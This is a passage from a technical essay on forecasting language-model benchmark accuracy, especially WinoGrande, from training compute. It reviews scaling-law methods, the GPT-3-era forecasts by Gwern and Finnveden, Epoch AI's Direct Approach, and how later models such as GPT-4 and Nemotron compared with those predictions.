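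Their first formula predicts loss from compute and from M, the number of tokens per parameter:

L = E + (*a* × M^η + *b* × M^−η) × C^−η

This is Hoffmann's formula with D replaced by M × N, assuming that parameters and tokens have the same exponent. The exponent η is half the shared exponent. For any fixed M, the reducible loss is a power law in compute. Over-training raises the curve but leaves its exponent unchanged. The measured losses match this, forming roughly parallel lines on log-log axes.

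The second formula is the link. It gives the share of wrong answers, averaged over many benchmarks:

error = ε − *k* × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and *k* and γ determine how quickly the error rate falls. Unusually for a bounded score, each reduction in loss removes more error than the previous one of the same size, and at a low enough loss the formula would give a negative error rate. Only the irreducible loss E prevents this, because L cannot fall below E and so the error rate cannot fall below ε − *k* × e^(−γE). The highest accuracy that the formula allows therefore depends on E, which is hard to estimate, as the refit of Hoffmann's data showed.

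Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss formula to five small models that took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. To fit a second formula, which converts loss into average error rate, they added a 1.4-billion-parameter model, bringing the total to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They then used both formulas to predict the average error rate on 17 tasks for a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as all six fitting models together. The prediction was off by 0.05% of the true error rate for one training dataset, 0.14% for another and 2.94% for the third. For a heavily over-trained model, with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, the prediction was off by 3.6%.

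These are very good results, though the 0.05% error is probably partly luck. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit, that error grows to 10.64%. The researchers also chose tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters already scored 10 points above chance. This sensibly avoids measuring noise, but it leaves out benchmarks on which small models can only guess, which are harder to forecast.

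Averages are also much easier to predict than single benchmarks. For the same 6.9-billion-parameter models, predictions of the error rate on ARC-Easy were off by 5% to 29%, depending on the training text. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, they were off by 26% to 82%. If the prediction errors on different tasks are independent, many of them cancel, and an average over 17 tasks has about a quarter of the noise of a single task. A forecast for WinoGrande alone does not benefit from this cancellation. The 17 tasks include one labelled "WinoGrand", but its citation is to the original Winograd Schema Challenge, so it is probably not WinoGrande.

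### The model ladder

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues aimed to predict performance on each benchmark separately in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). Their main change was to replace the loss on general text with a task loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. Task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Meta's Llama 3 team had used a similar approach for one benchmark, ARC-Challenge.

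The procedure has four steps:

1. Train 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each with 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter.
2. Fit the Chinchilla formula to their final task losses (L).
3. Fit an S-shaped link, accuracy = *a* / (1 + e^(−*k*(L − L₀))) + *b*, to about 1,400 pairs of task loss and accuracy. Most of these pairs come from copies of the models saved partway through training.
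4. Put the large model's size and number of tokens into the first formula, and put the resulting loss into the second.

The fitted value of *a* is negative, so accuracy falls from *b*, which is close to 100%, to roughly chance level as the loss rises. The small models never get near 100%, so Bhagia and colleagues supply the upper end by adding an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. This point keeps the fit stable, but it makes the ceiling an assumption, as in the two-point example.

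The ladder was tested on two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute of the first model and 1.3% of the second. Over eight benchmarks, the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the exam questions of MMLU, both errors were around 2 points or less. On ARC-Challenge, they were 10.4 and 11.1 points.

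Accuracy is difficult to predict partly because a steep curve from loss to accuracy magnifies errors in the loss. At its steepest point, the fitted HellaSwag curve changes by 2.3 points of accuracy for every 0.01 of task loss, compared with 0.9 points for MMLU. HellaSwag was still easy to predict because its task loss followed the formula closely. For ARC-Challenge, which was harder to predict, the first step missed the task loss by 7% for the smaller model and 9.4% for the larger.

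Bhagia and colleagues left WinoGrande out of their eight main benchmarks because they considered its task loss and accuracy too noisy. However, they report its prediction errors for the 7-billion-parameter model in an analysis of which tasks are predictable. The first step's prediction of task loss was off by 4.5%. The second step, which converts task loss into accuracy, was off by 23.7% when they used the model's true task loss, the largest such error among the ten tasks they compared. The error was only 8.9% when they used the predicted task loss instead, so the errors from the two steps must have partly cancelled. Even an 8.9% error would be about 7 points on a score of 75%, and there is no reason to expect the same cancellation for a larger model.

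The loss on correct answers also may not be the best quantity to put between compute and accuracy. When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on general web text instead, the average error fell to about 2 points for the smaller model and a little over 3 for the larger. They still prefer the loss on correct answers because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have more than 10,000 questions each and therefore give the most reliable comparison. By that standard, WinoGrande, with 1,267 validation questions, is a poor benchmark for judging any of these methods.

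### Pooling many model families

Training even a small ladder of models is expensive, and hundreds of open models already exist that could be used instead. Using them is difficult because different developers get different results from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that all models share a few underlying capabilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

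They write the capabilities of a model as a short list of numbers, S, and use three relationships:

- score on a standard benchmark ≈ γ · S
- S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν, where each model family has its own θ and ν
- ln(*e* / (1 − *e*)) ≈ β · S + α, where *e* is the normalised error rate on the task to be predicted

The dot means multiplying each capability by a weight and adding up the results. The third relationship is the same logistic link, with capabilities in place of compute.

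To find S, Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including WinoGrande. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second, which emphasises mathematics and coding, and a third, which mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each family, the first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect line).

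A forecaster can then fit the third relationship to models from every family without knowing how much compute any of them used. Ruan and colleagues report that this method predicts GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also registered their fitted formulas in advance so that others could check them against future models.

In this framework, WinoGrande scores help to measure capability, whereas in the ladder they are the target. If benchmark scores are linear in S, and S is linear in the logarithm of compute, then WinoGrande accuracy is linear in the logarithm of compute within each family. This relationship, the first of the three simple curves, may well describe the models in the sample, but it has to fail as accuracy nears its ceiling.

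The method is also of limited help in estimating compute, because pooling the families shows only which level of general capability goes with a given score. Converting that level into FLOP requires the family's θ and ν, which the developer of a new family has to estimate from its own models. The same issue undermines the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4, because the line between them mixes two families if their recipes differ in efficiency.

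### Straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. They fit accuracy to compute directly:

−ln(*p*) = A / C^α

Here *p* is again normalised accuracy, and the formula holds for a fixed number of tokens per parameter. It describes an asymmetric S-shaped curve that is steepest at *p* = 0.37, or 68% on WinoGrande, compared with 75% for the logistic curve, so it begins to flatten earlier. Close to the ceiling, the error rate follows a power law. Fitted to the GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores, the curve predicts that reaching 94% will take 2.0 further orders of magnitude of compute, which is between the estimates from the logistic curve and the simple power law.

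The researchers ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They excluded scores less than 5 points above chance from the fit. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

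On WinoGrande the formula missed by 1.2 points, the smallest error for this benchmark in any of the four studies. Sampling error on 1,267 questions is about as large, so the formula could hardly have done better over that distance. A more flexible formula with six coefficients, which allows a bend in the curve, missed by 3.6 points. However, each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks.

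Krajewski and colleagues also tried two-step methods on their own runs. Their direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two-step methods with a linear and a logistic link missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, since their single-step predictions of accuracy missed by more than 30 points on average. The two findings are easier to reconcile given that Bhagia's single-step formula had seven coefficients fitted to 16 models, whereas Krajewski's has two coefficients fitted to many more runs. The number of coefficients probably matters more here than the number of steps.

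The reported errors are not directly comparable because the predictions extrapolate over different ranges of compute. Krajewski's largest model used 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, while Bhagia's two targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. An average error of 4 points at 80 to 200 times the compute may be a better result than 2 points at 6.7 times. Nobody has tested the direct formula on WinoGrande over the two or more orders of magnitude in compute that a forecast of 94% accuracy would need.

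The published coefficients make it possible to see what such a forecast would look like. Krajewski and colleagues extend their formula to separate numbers of parameters and tokens, and for WinoGrande they obtain

−ln(*p*) = 22,017/N^0.469 + 22,097/D^0.424

At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 77% at 4 × 10²² FLOP, the largest budget tested. GPT-3 scored about the same with roughly eight times the compute. Extended further, the formula gives 94% at about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a model of around 600 billion parameters. All the curves through GPT-3 and GPT-4 require at least seven times as much compute to reach 94%. At GPT-4's estimated compute, the formula gives 93%, while GPT-4 scored 87.5%. Better data and training methods could explain the gap, or the true curve may flatten sooner than the formula does.

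Krajewski and colleagues tested the second possibility by adding a term for a ceiling below 100%. For WinoGrande, the fitted ceiling was 0.776. On the normalised scale that their procedure implies, this corresponds to a raw score of about 89%, so no amount of compute would reach 94%. They consider this value unlikely to be correct, because all the scores in the fit were far from perfect and so give little information about where the curve levels off. But the held-out runs could not rule out the ceiling, since the average prediction error was 1.22 points with it and 1.19 without it.

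## Published compute estimates and how they fared

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments but could not tell whether WinoGrande scores level off before 94%. In 2020, forecasters had only the scores of GPT-3's eight models. Three forecasters published interpretations of those scores that year and reached different views of WinoGrande.

### Three readings of GPT-3's scores

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, had suspected that the gains from scaling would fade at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3's loss showed no sign of this. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he therefore extended the benchmark graphs by eye and concluded that WinoGrande would "fall" by 10 trillion parameters. He did not define "fall", but it most naturally means reaching human accuracy. He thought models with trillions of parameters were affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each, compared with about $5 million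 for GPT-3.

*Predictions for GPT-N* (2020), an online post, was more cautious. It covers 63 benchmarks, counting sub-types, and examines whether accuracy on each was rising in a straight line or levelling off as models grew. The author compared the two shapes formally for a few benchmarks and judged the rest by eye. HellaSwag and nine others seemed to be levelling off. ARC and TriviaQA seemed to follow straight lines, so the post gives the model size at which each would reach 100%. It lists WinoGrande among the benchmarks that could fit either shape and gives no estimate for it.

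That was a fair conclusion from eight noisy points, since GPT-3's few-shot scores form a nearly straight line and its zero-shot scores flatten. As one reader pointed out, accuracy has to level off somewhere, but eight points from models that were mostly far from the ceiling could not show how soon.

Lukas Finnveden was the only one of the three to estimate compute, and he did so using the loss. The reason for this method is easy to see from Gwern's forecast.

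### Why 10 trillion parameters is not a compute estimate

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so estimating it requires a token count as well as a parameter count. The table shows three ways to train a model with 10 trillion parameters. The losses come from Hoffmann's original formula, and the costs assume GPT-3's price per operation, based on Gwern's figure of $5 million.

| Training tokens | Reason for choosing them | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Loss | Cost |
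|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | Same as GPT-3 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 57 | 1.96 | $290 million |
| 680 billion | Kaplan's rule | 4 × 10²⁵ | 130 | 1.91 | $650 million |
| 200 trillion | 20 per parameter | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 38,000 | 1.75 | $190 billion |

With only 300 billion tokens, most of the extra parameters would be wasted. Hoffmann's formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00, so 57 times the compute would lower the loss by less than 0.05. Gwern could not have known this in 2020, when Kaplan's rule was the best guide available. But his forecast fits training budgets that differ by a factor of almost 700, so checking it against a later model requires deciding which budget he meant.

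### Finnveden's route through the loss

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden sorted GPT-3's few-shot scores into the 11 categories used in the GPT-3 paper. He weighted the categories equally so that ten arithmetic tests would not dominate the average. WinoGrande shares a category with the older Winograd questions. He normalised each score, setting the maximum about 5 points above the human score where one was available. The maximum for WinoGrande is 99%, and GPT-3's score of 77.7% becomes 57% after normalisation.

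He then plotted the normalised scores against the logarithm of the loss and fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to most categories. He expected the straight lines to reach 90% too early. He thought the S-shaped curves gave a more sensible central estimate, but that they might be too pessimistic because the points still appeared to follow a straight line. He left one category, ANLI, out of both fits. Its writers had looked for questions that fooled earlier models, and only the largest GPT-3 had begun to improve on it.

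To convert loss into compute, Finnveden used Kaplan's joint formula for parameters and tokens, and for each loss he looked for the combination with the smallest product. He did not rely on Kaplan's compute law because it contradicts Kaplan's data law beyond roughly a trillion parameters, and the forecast had to go well past that point. In these combinations, the number of tokens grows as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters, so compute grows as N^1.74. Since the loss falls as N^−0.076, ten times the compute lowers it by about 10%, and a thousand times the compute by 26%.

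He concluded that near-optimal scores on these benchmarks were at least about three orders of magnitude of compute beyond GPT-3. That much compute would have cost about $1 billion in 2020, when a dollar bought some 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If developers kept scaling the same kind of model, he thought they would more likely than not reach such scores after five to six orders of magnitude, or 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He estimated that better software, after allowing for possible data shortages, would cut that cost about tenfold, and he expected cheaper hardware to reduce it further, to between $1 billion and $10 billion, within five to ten years.

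Finnveden acknowledged several uncertainties. Kaplan and colleagues give two slightly different sets of coefficients, and using the other set raises the compute estimate by a factor of two to five. GPT-3 had also used about six times as much compute as the formula gives for its loss, though he expected this gap to close for larger models. He was also unsure where the text would come from. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held a little over a trillion tokens, and he guessed that developers could find at least ten times as much elsewhere.

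He compared the result with a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who estimated the size of a "transformative" AI model from the computing power of the human brain. Her median parameter count was close to where his curves neared the maximum. He counted this as some evidence for her median, but it can't have been strong evidence, because her 80% interval ran from 3 × 10¹¹ parameters, not much larger than GPT-3, to 10¹⁸.

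### Gwern's estimate for human-level prediction

A footnote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* asks a different question, namely how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as people do. The calculation leaves benchmarks out entirely:

1. The GPT-3 paper fits the loss as L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, with C in petaflop-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop-days, which gives a loss of 1.73.
2. Gwern guesses that GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a human, so human level is a loss of about 0.86.
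3. Solving for C gives (2.57/0.86)^(1/0.048), or about 8 billion petaflop-days. That is 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

Gwern called his extrapolation irresponsible. He put the cost at around $10 trillion in 2020, falling to $1 billion by 2038 if the price of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months. If the compute of the largest training runs instead kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had for some years, one would reach the target in about 2027. He doubted that this trend would last, and it didn't. OpenAI released GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3, and at that pace it would have used about 1,000 times as much compute, but an estimate from outside OpenAI puts the increase at 64 times.

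Nearly all of the 2.2 million comes from the small exponent, because halving a quantity that falls as C^−0.048 takes 2^20.8 times the compute. This assumes that the whole loss can be halved, but on Hoffmann's formula it can't, because 1.69 of GPT-3's loss of 2.00 is irreducible. (The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the models split text into tokens differently.) If people instead have half of GPT-3's *reducible* loss, halving that takes only about 90 times the compute on Hoffmann's compute-optimal curve. Whether the formula includes an irreducible loss changes the answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

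The human level is also little more than a guess. Gwern found two datasets with figures for both people and models. On one, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 43 and people an estimated 12. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so these figures correspond to losses of 3.8 and 2.5. The other, LAMBADA, tests prediction of the last word of a passage. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 1.92 on it with examples in the prompt, which is within the range of 1 to 2 that OpenAI had given for people without citing a source.

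Finnveden objected that loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster than loss on general text, so the exponent for general text was the wrong one for estimating the compute needed to close the gap on LAMBADA. The figures in the footnote support this. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, zero-shot perplexity on LAMBADA fell from 8.6 to 3.0, which halves the loss. According to the essay, loss on general text also halved, but this seems to compare 3.3 bits for GPT-2 with 1.73 nats for GPT-3. In nats, the units of the natural logarithm, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the loss actually fell by about a quarter.

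### The Direct Approach

A model might do useful work long before it reaches human-level prediction. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, based their method on this idea. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls the method the Direct Approach. If an expert can't tell a model's work from a human's, the model must be at least as competent as the human. But a model can also be competent when its work is easy to tell from a human's, just as a program can play excellent Go in a style nobody would mistake for a person's. The compute needed for indistinguishable work is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competent work.

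They illustrate the idea with chess. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to recognise that a player is a program rather than another grandmaster. Almost all games are shorter than that, so the program must play at about grandmaster level or better.

The loss comes in because it measures how easily a judge could recognise the model's text. The reducible loss is what information theory calls the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real text and the model's predictions. It is also the average amount of evidence, in nats per token, that an ideal judge gains about whether a person or the model produced the text. The lower the reducible loss, the more text the judge has to read:

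tokens needed ≈ slowdown × required evidence / reducible loss

The slowdown accounts for human judges missing much of the evidence that an ideal judge would use. An ideal judge who stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 nats of evidence on average.

Epoch AI built a forecasting model on this method, and its inputs provide a worked example. Suppose the task is writing scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, and the slowdown is 53, the median in an internal poll. The text can then contain 53 × 1.76, or 93, nats of evidence before the judge is sure, which allows a reducible loss of 0.017 per token. Under Hoffmann's original formula, a compute-optimal model reaches that loss at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a million times GPT-4's estimated compute.

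This figure is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Because the reducible loss falls only as C^−0.154, doubling the length of text that has to pass as human multiplies the compute by about 90. The poll put the slowdown between 9.84 and 290 with 70% probability, and that range alone changes the compute by more than nine orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu plot their distribution on an axis that runs from 10⁵ to 10⁶⁵ FLOP. The estimate also depends on the scaling law. With the coefficients from the refit of Hoffmann's data, the same example needs about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the original figure. Epoch AI prints 306 for a coefficient that Hoffmann's team gave as 406.4, but this has a much smaller effect, roughly halving the requirement.

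The bound is soft because it holds only if the inputs are right. Hoffmann's team also fitted their law to internet text, which may be easier or harder to imitate than research papers. Epoch AI turned the bound into a central estimate by reducing each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size, so that 10³² became 10³⁰. It then added projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and obtained a 57% chance by 2030, with a median of 2029, of transformative AI, meaning a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Epoch AI warned against reading this as its authors' considered opinion.

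Others used the same reasoning to make their own estimates. *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, an online discussion of the approach, includes a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper bound of 10⁴⁰. In the comments on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one critic complained that forecasters were treating an upper bound as their overall view. The reply gave a personal estimate centred on 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

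No training run has come close enough to these figures to test them. But the method also makes predictions about smaller models, which is an advantage over estimates based on the brain. With the original formula and a slowdown of 53, a trained judge should need about 670 tokens, or just under 500 words, to recognise text from a compute-optimal model with GPT-4's estimated compute. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by paying volunteers to spot machine-written text as it appears one word at a time. Until someone does this carefully, the estimate depends mainly on a poll of colleagues.

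### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden's curves were easier to test, because larger models were soon evaluated on the same benchmarks. In April 2022, Google published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden added its scores to his graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) without refitting the curves. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so he worked out PaLM's position from its size and amount of training data.

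PaLM's average across the categories was right on the trend. SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was above its curve, common-sense reasoning and reading were on theirs, and the Winograd category, which includes WinoGrande, was below. Finnveden put little stock in the average because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily. He also thought that PaLM should have beaten the trend, since Google had had two more years to improve its methods, so a result exactly on the trend was slightly disappointing.

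By then Hoffmann's paper had appeared. Its scaling laws lowered compute forecasts extrapolated from benchmark scores, because a better split between parameters and tokens gives a lower loss for the same compute. They also raised forecasts based on the number of connections in the brain, such as Cotra's, because each parameter now needed more training data. In the discussion below his post, Finnveden reran his own copy of the brain-based model and found that its median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. A reader then estimated from superimposed graphs that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. Finnveden did not accept this estimate, because his own forecast had already assumed that data would need to grow faster than in Kaplan's compute law, and because the losses in the two papers were not comparable.

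The *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* series ends with a 2023 update, in which Finnveden redrew the graphs using the reducible loss from Hoffmann's formula and added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. Switching to reducible loss made the forecast more optimistic even before he added the new scores.

Neither developer had published its training compute. For PaLM-2, Finnveden relied on a press leak of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is consistent with Google's description, quoted in Willison's *PaLM 2*, which says the model is much smaller than PaLM but took more compute to train. Finnveden considered anything from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP plausible. The model's average score fell between his trend's predictions for those two amounts, which is weak confirmation because the range is so wide.

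OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original graph. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 was above the curve on ARC-Challenge, on the curve for HellaSwag, and below it on WinoGrande and on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. The average of the four was again on trend, or a little below it if one expected better algorithms to help.

The straight lines through GPT-3's few-shot scores on WinoGrande also overestimated GPT-4's score. At 64 times the compute of the largest GPT-3 model, the line through the smallest and largest models reaches 93%, and the line through the two largest reaches 90%. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, which is below the lower estimate by nearly three standard errors of GPT-4's score, though GPT-3's scores are uncertain too.

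*Predictions for GPT-N* looks fairly good by this comparison. It lists WinoGrande and DROP, the two tests on which GPT-4 disappointed, as unclear trends, and ARC as a straight line. HellaSwag was supposed to be levelling off but kept pace with Finnveden's curve. With four benchmarks, the agreement may well be chance.

Finnveden's prediction about the pace of progress held up better than the WinoGrande curve. In 2020 he said he would be somewhat surprised if 100 times GPT-3's compute brought near-optimal scores. GPT-4 used about 64 times GPT-3's compute and did not reach them. His price of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar was also about right. At that price, GPT-4's estimated compute would cost $83 million, while Epoch AI put the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million.

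A reader of the 2023 update suggested that models were less than two orders of magnitude of compute from 95%. Finnveden preferred to use the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM, because it covered more benchmarks, and estimated that a normalised average of 90% was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three. Starting from GPT-4, that gives 2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The second figure is just below the 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP he gave in 2020 for near-optimal scores, so his estimate changed little despite new scaling laws and two generations of models.

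On his scale, a normalised 90% on WinoGrande is a raw score of 94.1%, almost exactly the human level. If WinoGrande scores followed the average, models should match people with about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the scores had been below trend in both updates, so the compute requirement was probably higher. The earlier curves through GPT-3 and GPT-4 alone give a range of 3 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### WinoGrande scores after GPT-4

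Nobody can say which of those figures is right, because the developers of the largest models seem to have stopped publishing WinoGrande scores before any of their models reached 94% without fine-tuning. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, a copy of an older leaderboard, lists Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus at 88.5% with five examples. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compares prices and benchmark scores, still ranked it first in October 2026. The site ranks only models with a published score, so its ranking reflects what developers choose to report, not what the best models of 2026 could do.

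Its ranking is also incomplete. NVIDIA reported 89.5% for Nemotron-4-340B, an open model of 2024, without any examples in the prompt. These are the most useful results for judging the forecasts:

| Model | Year | Score | Examples in prompt | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 77.7% | 50 | 3.14 × 10²³ | Published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 87.5% | 5 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate |
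| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 88.5% | 5 | Unknown | None |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 2024 | 89.5% | 0 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and tokens |

Nemotron is particularly useful because its training compute can be calculated from published figures. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct* reports that the base model was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This happens to equal the compute for Gwern's 10 trillion parameters trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's formula predicts a much lower loss for Nemotron, 1.84 instead of 1.96, yet Nemotron still fell 4.5 points short of the human score. Gwern's forecast was therefore too optimistic if it meant a budget of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it remains untested if it meant 1.2 × 10²⁸.

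The formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to much smaller models gives 92.7% for Nemotron's parameters and tokens, about 3 points too high. GPT-3's zero-shot scores would have given a much worse prediction. The largest GPT-3 model scored 70.2% without examples, and extending the slope between the two largest models, 2.0 points per order of magnitude of compute, gives only 74% at Nemotron's compute. The same eight GPT-3 models therefore produced a few-shot trend that overestimated GPT-4's score and a zero-shot trend that greatly underestimated Nemotron's. Some of Nemotron's gain must come from better data and methods, since NVIDIA changed much more than the amount of compute.

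The three highest prompted scores are all between 87.5% and 89.5%, close to the ceiling of about 89% that Krajewski and colleagues obtained from their data and dismissed as unlikely. The scores don't establish such a ceiling. Two of the three models used nearly the same amount of compute, and the third's compute is unknown, so the scores may be close only because the models used similar amounts of compute.

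Fine-tuned models have gone well beyond it. ST-MoE-32B, a mixture-of-experts model with 269 billion parameters, tops HyperAI's list at 96.1%, 2 points above the human majority vote. A system that has seen enough of the training questions can therefore predict at least 96% of the answers, although some of what it learns may be the habits of the people who wrote the questions. Much smaller fine-tuned models can also score highly. CompassMTL scored 90.5%, more than Claude 3 Opus, with 567 million parameters, less than a three-hundredth as many as GPT-3.

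Researchers still use WinoGrande, mostly to test small models and compare training methods. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis family of open models, compares 16 small base models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Olmo. They score between 61% and 71%, so the test still separates them, and the best roughly match the largest GPT-3's score without examples. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) averages WinoGrande with three other tests to compare two architectures trained under matched conditions. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) uses WinoGrande as one of six tests to measure the effect of a fine-tuning method.

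WinoGrande has also become a routine check on models built for other purposes. *RedSage* (2026) reports WinoGrande results for a cybersecurity model, alongside other tests of general ability. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) uses human and machine translations of the questions to compare language models in Estonian. These studies add many scores between 60% and 75%, a range GPT-3 had already covered, but almost none near 94%, where the forecasts differ.

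## Why single benchmarks depart from the fitted curves

More scores near 94% would show which forecast is right only if WinoGrande accuracy follows a regular curve that far. Accuracy on a single benchmark often departs from a regular curve, although loss usually follows one. GPT-4's low WinoGrande score is a fairly mild example. Some of the irregularity comes from scoring, which converts a model's probabilities into right or wrong answers, and some comes from the questions themselves.

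### How often forecasts of accuracy miss

In a back-test, a forecaster sets aside the results of the largest models, fits a curve to the rest and compares the curve's predictions with the results set aside. For Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen did this with 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. To put models trained in very different ways on one axis, he used a scaling law to convert each model's parameters and training tokens into a loss, then converted the loss into the compute a compute-optimal model would need to reach it. He then fitted S-shaped curves to scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks.

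When extrapolated over one order of magnitude of compute, the curves missed the overall scores by 6 points on average, and the error grew with longer extrapolations. Although acceptable for predicting a score, that error is large for predicting compute. At GPT-3's few-shot slope on WinoGrande, 8.4 points per order of magnitude, 6 points correspond to a factor of five in compute. Owen's forecast has a similar spread. He expected BIG-Bench scores to pass the human level, which he put at 80%, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% chance by 5 × 10²⁶.

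Single tasks were harder to predict than the overall scores. More than half had errors below 10%, but some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, had much larger errors. The predictions still beat a simple baseline that used each task's average score. Earlier analyses of only a few models had found performance unpredictable, and Epoch AI attributes part of this to the lack of data.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models and sorted them by how accuracy changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly, following the kind of formula that Gadre's team had used. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. The accurate forecasts from Gadre's team were only for an average over 17 selected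 tasks.

The 39% is the share of tasks whose data followed the formula, not the share that can be forecast. Lourie and colleagues did not judge how well the formula predicted larger models, and they counted a sudden rise as irregular even where an S-shaped curve might fit it. Still, a forecaster who picks one of these tasks at random and assumes that it follows the formula will be wrong more often than right.

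Whether models follow the same curve also depends on the text used to measure loss. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, which is more mixed. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models seemed far better at HellaSwag for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, so its models have a low loss on code without being better at everyday English.

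Small differences in the test can also change the trend. Ten of Gadre's tasks also appear in DataDecide, a public collection of small models trained on different texts. Lourie and colleagues compared the two sets of results on the same measure of loss and found clear differences on three tasks. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Accuracy on MMLU rose in both, but with very different amounts of noise.

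### From the probability of an answer to a score

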